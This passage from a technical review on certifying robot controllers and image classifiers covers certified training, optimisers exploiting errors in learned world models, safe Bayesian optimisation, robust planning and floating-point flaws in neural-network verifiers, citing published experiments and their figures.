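| Indoor, off-the-shelf network | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% → 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% → 87.2% |

The two indoor versions use the same simulated robot and the same safety rules. The version with the larger certified volume needed nine times as many overrides, and its success rate fell by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the other. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the override rate also depends on which states the robot visits. A search that maximised certified volume could make this worse, because certifying inputs that never occur would count as much as certifying those on the robot's usual route.

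The shielded robots had no violations in the simulated tests. A physical robot then made 18 indoor runs with the shield and had no collisions. Without the shield, 27.8 per cent of runs ended in a collision. The success rate was 61.1 per cent with or without the shield. Eighteen runs without a collision certify a collision rate of at most 15.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This bound is weak, but it applies to the states the robot actually visits and can be computed without knowing d̄.

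Corsi and colleagues object that testing can't establish very high reliability. The objection is fair for a safety probability of 99.999 per cent, which would take about 300,000 clean runs to establish. But a verifier that tolerates errors in 0.5 per cent of the certified volume can't establish that probability either, unless the robot seldom visits the part where the errors lie. Testing the finished policy is practical for more modest targets. A thousand clean runs would certify a collision rate of at most 0.3 per cent, provided the engineers didn't adjust the policy during testing.

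## Neural networks trained to raise their own robustness bound

Researchers have maximised loose bounds most often in image classification. This practice, called certified training, lets them compare the bound with two other measurements of the same network.

The bounds concern adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, but enough to make a network answer wrongly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an attacker may usually change every colour value by up to 2 or 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Researchers write these limits as ε = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. They then report three percentages of the test images:

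- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly.
- Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after a program has searched for a harmful change.
- Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that no permitted change produces a wrong answer.

An attack can miss a harmful change to an image, and a verifier can fail to certify an image on which the network is robust. The share of images on which the network is robust therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Few of the robot experiments in earlier sections give both a lower and an upper bound.

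### Two ways to lower the loss

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Gowal and colleagues use interval bound propagation to find the range of every score over all permitted changes to an image. They then form a pessimistic set of scores, with the correct class at the bottom of its range and every other class at the top. If the correct class still wins, the image is certified. The training loss is

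loss = κ · ℓ(actual scores) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(pessimistic scores),

where ℓ is a penalty that falls as the correct class pulls ahead. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then gradually lowers κ to ½ and raises ε to its full value.

Gradient descent can reduce the pessimistic part by making the network more robust or by making it easier to bound. Suppose the correct class leads its rival by 5a − 4b, where a and b are two copies of one brightness value between 0.4 and 0.6. The lead equals the brightness, so it never falls below 0.4. Interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and returns 5 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.6 = −0.4, which is too low to certify the classification. Adding 0.5 to the correct class's score raises the true minimum to 0.9 and the bound to 0.1. Changing the weights from 5 and −4 to 1 and 0 instead raises the bound to 0.4 without changing the lead for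 any image. The pessimistic loss depends only on the bound, so training combines both kinds of change in whatever proportion lowers the loss fastest.

In a real network, shrinking weights that have opposing effects usually changes the network's answers. The network may need the difference between two similar features to tell a cat from a dog, so tightening the bound this way can reduce accuracy.

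To measure how far their networks had adapted to the verifier, Gowal and colleagues rechecked them with an exact solver, allowing ten minutes per image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval bounds certified 31.6 per cent of the images and the solver certified 32.0 per cent. At 2/255 the figures were 44.1 and 50.0 per cent. Training had therefore removed most of the looseness in the interval bounds.

Training on interval bounds had also made the networks much more robust. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1, attacks with ε = 0.2 fooled an ordinary network on 99.6 per cent of the images. For the network trained on interval bounds, the solver showed that attacks of that size could succeed on at most 4.5 per cent.

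### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

If loose bounds distort training, the obvious remedy is to train with tighter ones. Several methods replace intervals with sloping lines that track how values vary together. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared five such approximations, called relaxations, using each for both training and certification.

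| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 | Continuous | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | yes | low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | no | low |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | no | high |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | yes | high |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | no | high |

The tightness score reflects how many images each relaxation certifies on one ordinary network as ε grows. Intervals were the loosest relaxation but gave the best result in both columns. There were exceptions, such as one network that reached 41.1 per cent with CROWN-IBP (R) and 40.4 per cent with intervals on a set of clothing pictures.

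The paradox comes from how the networks are optimised. If one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, it certifies every image the other does, on any network. The best network for the looser relaxation therefore scores at least as well under the tighter one. A perfect optimiser training with the tighter relaxation would find a network at least that good, but gradient descent often doesn't.

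Jovanović and colleagues attribute this partly to jumps in the loss. An example is a network that adds a weight w to an input between −1 and 1, applies a ReLU and adds 1. For any w between −1 and 1, its lowest output is exactly 1, which is also the bound that intervals give. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a straight line, either zero or the ReLU's own input, chosen by a rule of thumb. When w is at or just below 0, it uses zero and gets the correct bound of 1. When w is just above 0, it uses the input and the bound becomes w. A tiny increase in w can therefore drop the bound from 1 to almost 0, but the slope just before the drop is zero, so gradient descent is not steered away from it.

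The other part of the explanation is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound becomes as the first layer's weights move along a line. With intervals, the bound consists of straight pieces. With DeepZ or CROWN, it is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can reach 2 · 3^B · M^(B+1), where M is the width of the layers and B grows with depth. For three weight layers of 100 units each, B is 1, so the degree can reach 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

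The five relaxations differ in several ways, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for a cause, but Jovanović and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They widened every interval by 2 on each side before each ReLU, and certified accuracy on MNIST fell to 73.4 per cent. They then made the extra width jump up and down as the weights changed, without ever exceeding 2, so that these bounds were all tighter than the ones with constant widening. Certified accuracy was 78.3 per cent with few jumps, 68.0 per cent with about a hundred times as many, and 11.3 per cent, hardly better than guessing, with a thousand times as many. Jumps alone can evidently ruin training, although this test doesn't establish how much of the gap between CROWN and intervals they explain.

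Later researchers have tried to smooth the loss instead of loosening the bound, as in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024). Intervals are still at the core of all recent leading methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

### Certified and adversarial training on the same network

The leading methods no longer train on a true bound on the worst-case loss. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on an attacked image, and SABR computes intervals over only a small box around an attacked image. A sound verifier still checks the finished network.

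In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods with the same seven-layer architecture and more careful tuning. They also included adversarial training, which trains on attacked images without computing any bound. Two versions appear below, a standard one called PGD and a stronger one called EDAC. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 91.3 per cent.

| ε | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
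|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | adversarial (PGD) | 88.7% | 72.4% | ≈0 |
| 2/255 | intervals only | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | adversarial (PGD) | 78.7% | 35.9% | ≈0 |
| 8/255 | adversarial (EDAC) | 79.0% | 42.5% | ≈0 |
| 8/255 | intervals only | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

The zeros mean that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, not that the networks are fragile. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran a similar check on 500 images and certified 1.2 per cent at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

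At 2/255, the adversarially trained network is probably more robust. It classifies 72.4 per cent of the test images correctly under attack, while the MTL-IBP network can be robust on at most 67.7 per cent. The order would be reversed only if the attacks on the adversarially trained network had missed harmful changes on more than 4.7 per cent of all the test images. Gowal and colleagues show that attacks can miss such changes. In their example, a long attack from ten starting points failed to get a handwritten eight misclassified, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a "two". Mao and colleagues used a strong combination of attacks, however, so an error that large seems unlikely. Insisting on a certificate at 2/255 therefore probably sacrifices a little real robustness, as well as ten points of clean accuracy.

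At a perturbation radius of 8/255, certified training matches PGD training in accuracy under attack but falls well short of EDAC, and its clean accuracy is about 25 points below that of either.

### A cheap verifier prefers the weaker network

The network trained only on intervals has a nearly exact bound at 2/255, with a gap of 0.1 points between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. The MTL-IBP network has a gap of 3.3 points but is far more robust. Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern across methods, with the highest certified accuracy at small ε coming from the networks with the loosest interval bounds.

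The advantage of these networks shows only under a strong verifier. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retrained several methods with their published settings at 2/255 and checked them with CROWN, a fast but incomplete verifier.

| Training | Clean | Certified by CROWN | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.4% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
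| MTL-IBP | 80.0% | 50.1% | 68.8% |
| SABR | 79.7% | 46.3% | 64.1% |

An engineer who picked the network with the highest CROWN bound would choose the one trained only on intervals, which can be robust on at most 57.5 per cent of the images. The original MTL-IBP network, trained with the same settings as the one in the table, had a certified accuracy of 63.2 per cent under a complete verifier, which keeps splitting the problem into smaller cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. The engineer would therefore lose at least five percentage points of real robustness and nearly 13 of clean accuracy. This is a measured example of the choice between policies A and B in the first section.

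The remedy here is to use a better verifier when choosing between networks, though not necessarily the slowest one. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image and still identified the same best networks. They also argue that the field should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of spending ever more time on each proof. That would make certificates more practical, but if it meant relying on CROWN alone, it would favour the weaker network in the table.

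### Progress since 2018, and what it costs

Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method with 300 training runs per benchmark and looked for the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. At 2/255, SABR reached 82.0 per cent clean and 64.1 per cent certified accuracy. At 8/255, plain interval training reached 51.0 per cent clean and 35.4 per cent certified accuracy, about as good as anything newer. Gowal and colleagues had certified 32.0 per cent at 8/255 in 2018, so certified accuracy at that radius has risen by little more than three points in eight years.

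Some of the published figures are also too high because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. Each certificate still holds for its image, but the percentage is an estimate for images in general, so the optimizer's curse applies to it. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation images at 2/255, every method did worse on the test set. They took the validation images from the training set, so part of the drop may come from having less data to train on.

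In the tests by Mao and colleagues at 2/255, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points compared with ordinary training, and MTL-IBP lowered it by a further 9.9. Roughly, the first loss comes from making the network robust and the second from making its robustness provable. At 8/255 the corresponding losses are 12.6 and 24.4 points.

The amount of accuracy lost by training a network to be certifiable varies. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP lost only 0.3 points of clean accuracy, and 98.4 per cent of the images were certifiable. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, so the bound doesn't rule out an accurate network. In practice, the size of the network and the difficulty of finding good weights limit accuracy.

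De Palma recovered some of the lost accuracy by using an adversarially trained network as a teacher. An extra term in the loss pulls the new network's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. At 2/255, averaged over six runs, this raised clean accuracy from 79.8 to 81.6 per cent, accuracy under attack from 69.0 to 70.6 and certified accuracy from 63.5 to 64.4. What the teacher had learned about the images helped the new network, even though the teacher itself could hardly be certified. At 8/255 only clean accuracy clearly improved.

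### What changes in a control loop

A robot's action determines what its camera sees next, while a classifier's answer has no effect on the next test image. This matters because some images are hard to certify with any method. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks on MNIST at ε = 0.3, each of which certified about 94 per cent of 10,000 images. None of the six could certify 452 of the images, though if their failures had been independent, they would have had practically none in common. A robot that stops in front of a hard scene could therefore lose its certificate for many frames in a row, and a search for certifiable policies might favour ones that steer the robot towards scenes that are easy to verify.

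The certificate also covers less of what matters in controlling a robot. Test images are already labelled, so proving that a classifier's correct answer can't change proves that it stays correct. A controller has no list of correct actions, and whether an action is safe depends on where it leads, so its certificate also relies on a model of the robot's motion. The classifier's bound needs no such model because the network's weights are known exactly. A controller's bound can also become looser over the steps of a run, as it did in the formula that favoured short routes.

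Lost accuracy also has different consequences. A misclassified photograph slightly lowers a classifier's test score, but a robot that mistakes a table for open floor may drive into it. A reach-avoid bound would count that collision as a failure if the model included the camera and its errors, whereas a bound that covered only small changes to the camera image would not.

The argument that a perfect optimiser would benefit from tighter bounds also applies to controllers, as does the risk that jumps in the loss will mislead gradient descent. These experiments tested only classifiers, so they do not show how much either matters for a controller.

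## Policies optimised inside a learned model that is wrong

Engineers often certify a controller using a model fitted to recorded data. Such a model is too pessimistic about some states and too optimistic about others. Optimising a policy in the model steers it away from the states where the model is too pessimistic and towards those where it is too optimistic.

Suppose a robot's recordings all come from speeds of up to 1 metre per second, and it needs half a metre to stop from that top speed. A model that extrapolates in a straight line predicts a stopping distance of 1 metre at 2 metres per second, but the robot would need 2 metres because real stopping distances grow roughly with the square of the speed. If the robot has to reach the doorway within a time limit, driving faster raises the predicted chance of success, so the search picks speeds at which the prediction is wrong. If the model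 had predicted 3 metres instead, the search would have kept to lower speeds, which might have made the robot late but would not have caused a collision.

Researchers call this model exploitation. It resembles the optimizer's curse, but a policy also determines which states the robot visits, so it can return to the same favourable error at every step. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 163 works, also warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

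A sound verifier doesn't prevent any of this, because its bound applies only to the model. It would correctly prove that the modelled robot stops within 1 metre.

### How far two models can disagree

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some disagreement between models about which policies are better is almost unavoidable. It calls two models exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in one model and lower in the other. For systems with finitely many states and actions, this holds for any two models unless they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. The theorem requires policies that can vary continuously, for instance by choosing actions with slightly different probabilities.

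In the proof, if a small change to a policy raises its score in one model and lowers it in the other, the two models rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. If no such change exists, the models must rank all policies alike. The theorem also covers sets of near-optimal policies, so restricting the search to good policies doesn't rule out a misranked pair. But the theorem only proves that such a pair exists. The two policies' scores may differ only slightly, and a search may never find them.

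A second theorem limits the size of the disagreement. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let H be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps whose rewards count. Let δ be the largest error in the model's one-step probabilities, over all states and actions. No pair of policies is then misranked by more than ε in both models if

H ≤ ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For δ = 0.001 and H = 50, this gives ε = 2.3, out of a total reward of at most 50. For H = 100 it gives 9.0 out of 100, so the possible error roughly doubles as a share of the total. But δ also has to account for states that no recording covers, where nobody knows the error. At 2 metres per second, the braking model's δ could be close to 1.

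### An agent trained inside its own simulation

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration using a scene from the computer game Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. They trained one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. They then used an evolutionary search to tune a small controller to survive as long as possible in the predicted game, without playing the real one.

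In early experiments, the controller found ways to move that kept the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as an input, and Ha and Schmidhuber point out that this made the model's weaknesses easier to find.

Raising a setting called the temperature makes the simulation more random. The table gives average scores with standard deviations, and each average for the real game is over 100 games.

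| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

Anyone who chose the temperature by the simulated score would pick 0.10 and get a controller no better than random actions. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at this temperature the simulated monsters never shoot, whatever the player does. Nearly every policy therefore scores close to the maximum, which left the search nothing to learn from, so this row is not really a case of exploitation. At 1.00 the simulation overstated the score by 277 steps, and some of that may come from exploitation. The table omits the random policy's simulated score, which would have helped to show how much of the excess was there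 before the search began.

The best controller came from a simulation that was harder than the real game. Extra randomness acts as a crude form of pessimism, because tricks that need precise predictions stop working reliably. Too much randomness makes the simulation too hard to learn from, and the score falls again. Finding the right temperature required testing all five controllers in the real game, which is harmless in Doom but could be dangerous with a robot.

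### Evidence from newer world models

Robot researchers now often train policies in learned simulations, usually called world models, because the robot can practise there without breaking anything. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes model exploitation as the failure mode of this approach. Direct measurements are harder to find. Wang and colleagues report that few studies trace an error all the way from a prediction to its consequences, and they list this among the main limitations of their evidence.

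*Dream-MPC* (2026) found little sign of the problem. Its method plans a short way ahead in a learned model and replans after each step. On a task in which a simulated two-link pendulum swings itself upright, the predicted and actual returns differed only slightly over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the short planning horizon and constant replanning, which fits the theorem about horizons. However, the comparison covers only one task, and average returns could match even if the model missed a rare collision.

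### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Safe Bayesian optimisation combines a learned model with a certificate. Engineers use it to tune a controller on the physical machine when a bad setting could break something. The algorithm has to find a setting with high performance without trying any whose performance is below a safe minimum.

The learned model is a Gaussian process, which predicts a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting. The standard deviation is small near settings already tested and large far from them. The certified lower bound is μ(x) − βσ(x). SafeOpt, a popular algorithm of this kind, uses this bound and a limit on how fast f changes to show which settings are safe, and tests only those. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might extend the safe region, it picks the one with the most uncertain prediction, measured by the gap between its upper and lower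 bounds.

The guarantee depends on β. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), every setting the algorithm tries is safe with high probability if the function's norm is at most B. The norm measures how complicated a function is, and increases with large or rapid fluctuations. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the function within that limit. The correct β is B plus a term that allows for measurement noise.

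Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they know, every implementation had replaced this formula with a heuristic, often a fixed value such as 2, 3 or 4. To test the effect, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, for 20 trials per run. They used either β = 2 or the formula with different values of B. With the formula, at most 1 per cent of runs should include an unsafe trial.

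| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs, average over functions | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe runs, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never got started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% |
| Final performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% |

(Final performance is the share of the possible improvement over h that the algorithm achieved.)

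The figures for the worst function correspond to 2,862 and 1,338 unsafe runs out of 10,000, which Fiedler and colleagues quote in their text as results for a single function. The averages are far lower. With B = 2.5, the average of 0.86 per cent is within the promised 1 per cent, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. An engineer has only one machine and can't tell whether its function is one of the bad ones.

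The model's length scale, which sets the assumption about how quickly f varies between settings, can also be wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues made it four times too long, 12.57 per cent of all runs were unsafe. They also report 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. One of these figures must be a mistake, because the overall rate can't exceed the rate for the worst function.

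Engineers can't look up B. They may know how quickly a motor's behaviour changes with its settings, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to turn this into a numerical limit on the norm in realistic cases. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that algorithms like SafeOpt can't currently be made safe in practice as long as they need this limit. A very cautious guess can keep the algorithm from starting, as happened in more than two-thirds of the runs at twice the correct norm.

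*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the norm from data, with statistical guarantees, and tests the algorithm in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum. But data alone can't give an upper bound on the norm, because the function may have a narrow spike between the tested settings, so any such estimate also needs an assumption about which functions are likely.

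Fiedler and colleagues' algorithm, LoSBO, drops the norm from the safety check. It requires a limit E on the measurement noise and a limit L_f on how fast the function changes. After measuring y at one setting, it accepts another setting at distance d if y − E − L_f d ≥ h. With y = 0.90, E = 0.05, L_f = 2 and h = 0.50, it can move up to 0.175 away. LoSBO had no unsafe runs on the same functions, and its final performance was 90.9 per cent, better than SafeOpt's with any of the four choices.

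The new assumptions are easier for an engineer to judge, but they can also be wrong. If the true rate of change in the example is 4, performance at a distance of 0.175 could be as low as 0.15. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L_f from the function itself and added 10 per cent. An engineer with an unknown machine can't do that, and estimating L_f from trials requires trials that are already safe.

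### Planning for the worst model in a set

A more general fix is to replace the single model with a set of models and certify the policy for the worst of them. If the true dynamics are in the set, the bound holds for the real system, whichever policy the search picks.

An interval Markov decision process is a simple version. It divides the state space into cells and gives each probability of moving from one cell to another as a range. The value of a cell is then

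V_k(x) = max over u of min over P of Σ P(x′) V_{k+1}(x′),

where u is the action and P is any set of probabilities that lie within their ranges and add up to 1.

For example, a robot beside a table can drive fast or slowly, and it may end up in a clear cell, a cramped cell or against the table. The recordings contain few fast runs, so the ranges for driving fast are wide.

| Next cell | Value | Estimate | Range | Worst case |
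|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70–0.95 | 0.70 |
| Cramped | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05–0.20 | 0.15 |
| Table | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.15 | 0.15 |

To find the worst case, we start with every probability at the bottom of its range. The three minimums add up to 0.76, which leaves 0.24 to distribute. The table has the lowest value, so we first add as much to its probability as the range allows, which is 0.14. The remaining 0.10 goes to the cramped cell. The robust value of driving fast is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.785, compared with 0.888 using the estimates alone.

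For driving slowly, the estimates are 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, and many recordings confine each to within 0.02. The estimated value is 0.866 and the robust value is 0.847. A search that uses only the estimates selects driving fast, while a robust search selects driving slowly. If the estimates are right, the robust choice lowers the safety value by 0.022. This caution is reasonable because the wide ranges for driving fast reflect missing data.

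*Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to random disturbances. It starts from recorded disturbances and considers every distribution within a Wasserstein distance θ of them. This distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. If every recorded push on a robot would have to be 0.2 units stronger to knock it into the table, then θ = 0.01 allows the worst case to strengthen 5 per cent of the pushes by that much, so the robust bound allows for a 5 per cent chance of collision. At θ = 0, the method considers only the recorded distribution. As θ grows, the computed probability of staying safe falls towards its value under the single worst disturbance.

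The difficulty of the full calculation grows exponentially with the dimension of the state, and typically also with that of the disturbance. For safety specifications, Chen and colleagues therefore also define a distributionally robust barrier certificate. Its simplest form differs from the barrier certificate of Jagtap and colleagues only in requiring that the average of B at the next state rise by at most c under every distribution in the set, instead of under one assumed distribution. The formula for the bound stays the same, and the sum-of-squares search still works for polynomial systems. Chen and colleagues report that policies designed this way succeeded considerably more often when the designer knew little about the disturbances.

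In both methods, the worst case may differ at every step. The bound therefore covers a floor that stays slippery throughout a run, a case that a model can get badly wrong if it redraws its weights at each step. This also makes the bound looser, because it combines worst cases that no single floor would produce. If this lowers the bound by 1 per cent per step, it multiplies the bound by 0.99^50 = 0.605 over 50 steps. Chen and colleagues accept the looseness because keeping the worst case fixed throughout the run makes the calculation intractable.

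### Penalties for uncertainty and new data

Another fix takes less computation. It keeps one model and penalises policies for relying on uncertain predictions. MOReL, one of the methods that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reviews, sends the simulated robot to a dead-end state whenever it attempts a transition for which the model's prediction is too uncertain. The threshold is hard to set because, according to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a strict one discards useful simulated experience, while a loose one admits states that the model can't predict.

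Such penalties depend on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, and the two approximations that Wicker and colleagues compared gave widely different estimates. A common approach is to train several models and penalise differences between their predictions. In the braking example, several models that extrapolate in a straight line would all predict 1 metre, so the penalty would be small where it is needed. A penalised score is a certified bound only if the penalty is at least as large as the model's error everywhere, and a search will tend to find places where the penalty is too small.

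The most direct repair is to run the chosen policy, record what happens and refit the model. If the robot overshoots at 2 metres per second, the next model is fitted to data that include the overshoot. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating these steps for harder tasks, where random actions never reach most of the interesting states. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, describes a system called DayDreamer that does this on physical robots, updating its world model and policy while the latest policy gathers new experience. The survey also describes MBPO, which limits the build-up of errors by simulating only short stretches that start from recorded states.

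New data correct the model errors that the policy exploits, but only after the robot has made the mistake. Each round of data also changes the model, so the previous certificate no longer applies, and the next search may find a different error. Engineers can reduce the danger by raising the speed in small steps, but to know how large a step is safe, they again need a limit on how quickly the robot's behaviour can change.

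### Testing whether the set contains the truth

A robust certificate depends on the true dynamics lying in the set. Statistics can partly support this assumption. If the robot has performed an action in some cell 100 times and never slid into the table, the upper limit on the chance of sliding is again about 3 per cent. But that limit covers a single range, and all the ranges have to hold at once. If there are 10,000, 95 per cent confidence in the whole set requires raising this limit to 11.5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the chance of sliding is the same throughout the cell, and it doesn't cover a floor that is missing from the recordings.

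Further data can show that the set is wrong but can't prove that it is right. SafeOpt has the same limitation, since measurements can show that the norm exceeds B but never that it is smaller. The most useful data come from the chosen policy, because a model can predict the old recordings well and still fail in the states that the search leads to.

The simplest test counts whole runs. If a policy has a certified bound of 0.90, then 16 or more failures in 100 new runs are good evidence against the certificate, because that many failures would occur at most 4 per cent of the time if the bound were true. The test isn't very sensitive, since a policy that succeeds 85 per cent of the time would fail it in only about 43 per cent of cases.

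Wang and colleagues suggest checking, without moving the robot, whether the optimiser selects trajectories on which the model is uncertain or on which several models disagree. If the chosen trajectories are consistently more uncertain than the rejected ones, the search is probably exploiting the model. This check can't detect an error that all the models share, such as the straight-line braking distance, so the robot still has to make some runs.

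## Rounding errors and bugs in neural network verifiers

Rounding errors and verifier bugs can both make a certificate false. A verifier's soundness proof is about real numbers, but the verifier computes with rounded numbers, and the policy network usually does too.

### How a theorem about real numbers fails

Neural networks often run in single precision, a floating-point format that keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Near 10⁸, the numbers it can store are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, and (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

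Suppose a robot is x metres off course, with x between 0 and 3, and its policy computes the steering correction as (10⁸ + x) − 10⁸. In exact arithmetic the correction equals x, so a verifier that models the computation with real numbers can prove that the robot returns to its course. In single precision the correction is 0 for every such x, so the robot never turns. This error belongs to the model gap p − p_M, because the robot runs a different policy from the one in the model.

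Rounding inside the verifier affects L itself. Suppose a state is safe only when (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ is at most 0.5. The exact value is 1, so the state is unsafe, but a verifier that evaluates the expression in single precision gets 0 and certifies the state as safe. Any numerical check can fail this way, including the grid-and-Lipschitz check of Žikelić and colleagues, unless the program accounts for rounding error.

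### Fixed networks and chosen weights

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding errors in real networks are large enough to produce false certificates. In one setting, an attacker could choose the network's inputs but not alter the network. The verifier was MIPVerify, which is complete and turns the robustness question into an optimisation problem for a commercial solver. Jia and Rinard took 32 certified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and adjusted their brightness until the network was only just robust according to MIPVerify. They then searched for permitted changes to these images that altered the network's answer, testing five implementations of the same network on CPUs and GPUs. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 32 of which used a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors.

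CROWN, the fast but incomplete verifier from the section on image classifiers, did not make these mistakes. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images, but its bounds were too loose to certify any of the adjusted ones, where a rounding error could have made a certificate false. The looseness protected against rounding errors by accident, as it also did against errors in the model.

The protection failed in the other setting, where the attacker could also choose the network's weights and architecture. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN certified as robust and found a harmful change under all five implementations. They consider this threat practical because someone might use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source.

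Policy synthesis resembles the setting with chosen weights, except that an optimiser chooses them and nobody intends to mislead. If a verifier wrongly gives the top score to one policy in a million, a test on 1,000 random policies has a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a policy. A random search through a million policies has a 63 per cent chance, and a search guided by the scores may be even more likely to find one.

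### Which errors a search would favour

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured how much the choice of weights matters, using an existing, formally verified certifier. The certifier computes in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors, but the networks ran in single precision. It certifies an image if the top class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than a Lipschitz constant times the size of the permitted change.

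Murray found false certificates for three normally trained networks, but only for permitted changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The standard limits for these networks are between 0.141 and 0.3, and at those limits his search found no false certificate for any test image. He then gave the networks large internal terms that cancel in exact arithmetic, like the 10⁸ in the sum above.

| Network | False certificates, trained weights | False certificates, altered weights | Share of certified images, altered weights |
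|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 370 | 7.9% |

The search could have missed some, so these are minimum figures. The altered networks were almost as accurate as before, with the MNIST network's accuracy falling from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent.

A policy search would not necessarily find such weights. The large terms don't change the certifier's calculation, so adding or removing them doesn't affect the score that the search maximises. A mistake in the verifier's own calculation is more dangerous because it can raise the score directly, which steers the search towards the policies it affects. Bugs can also do more harm than ordinary rounding. An error of 10⁻⁶ per step hardly changed the barrier bound in an earlier section, whereas a bug that misreads part of the network can make the bound wrong by any amount.

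### Networks with planted counterexamples

Such bugs are hard to detect because nobody knows the right answer for difficult networks. In the 2023 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, a tool called Marabou reported a proof for every instance in one benchmark. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, dealt with this problem by training networks that have known counterexamples. Their method has three steps:

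1. Choose an input, then choose a point near the edge of the permitted range around it.
2. Train a small network to misclassify that point, while training it against attacks so that it classifies the rest of the range correctly.
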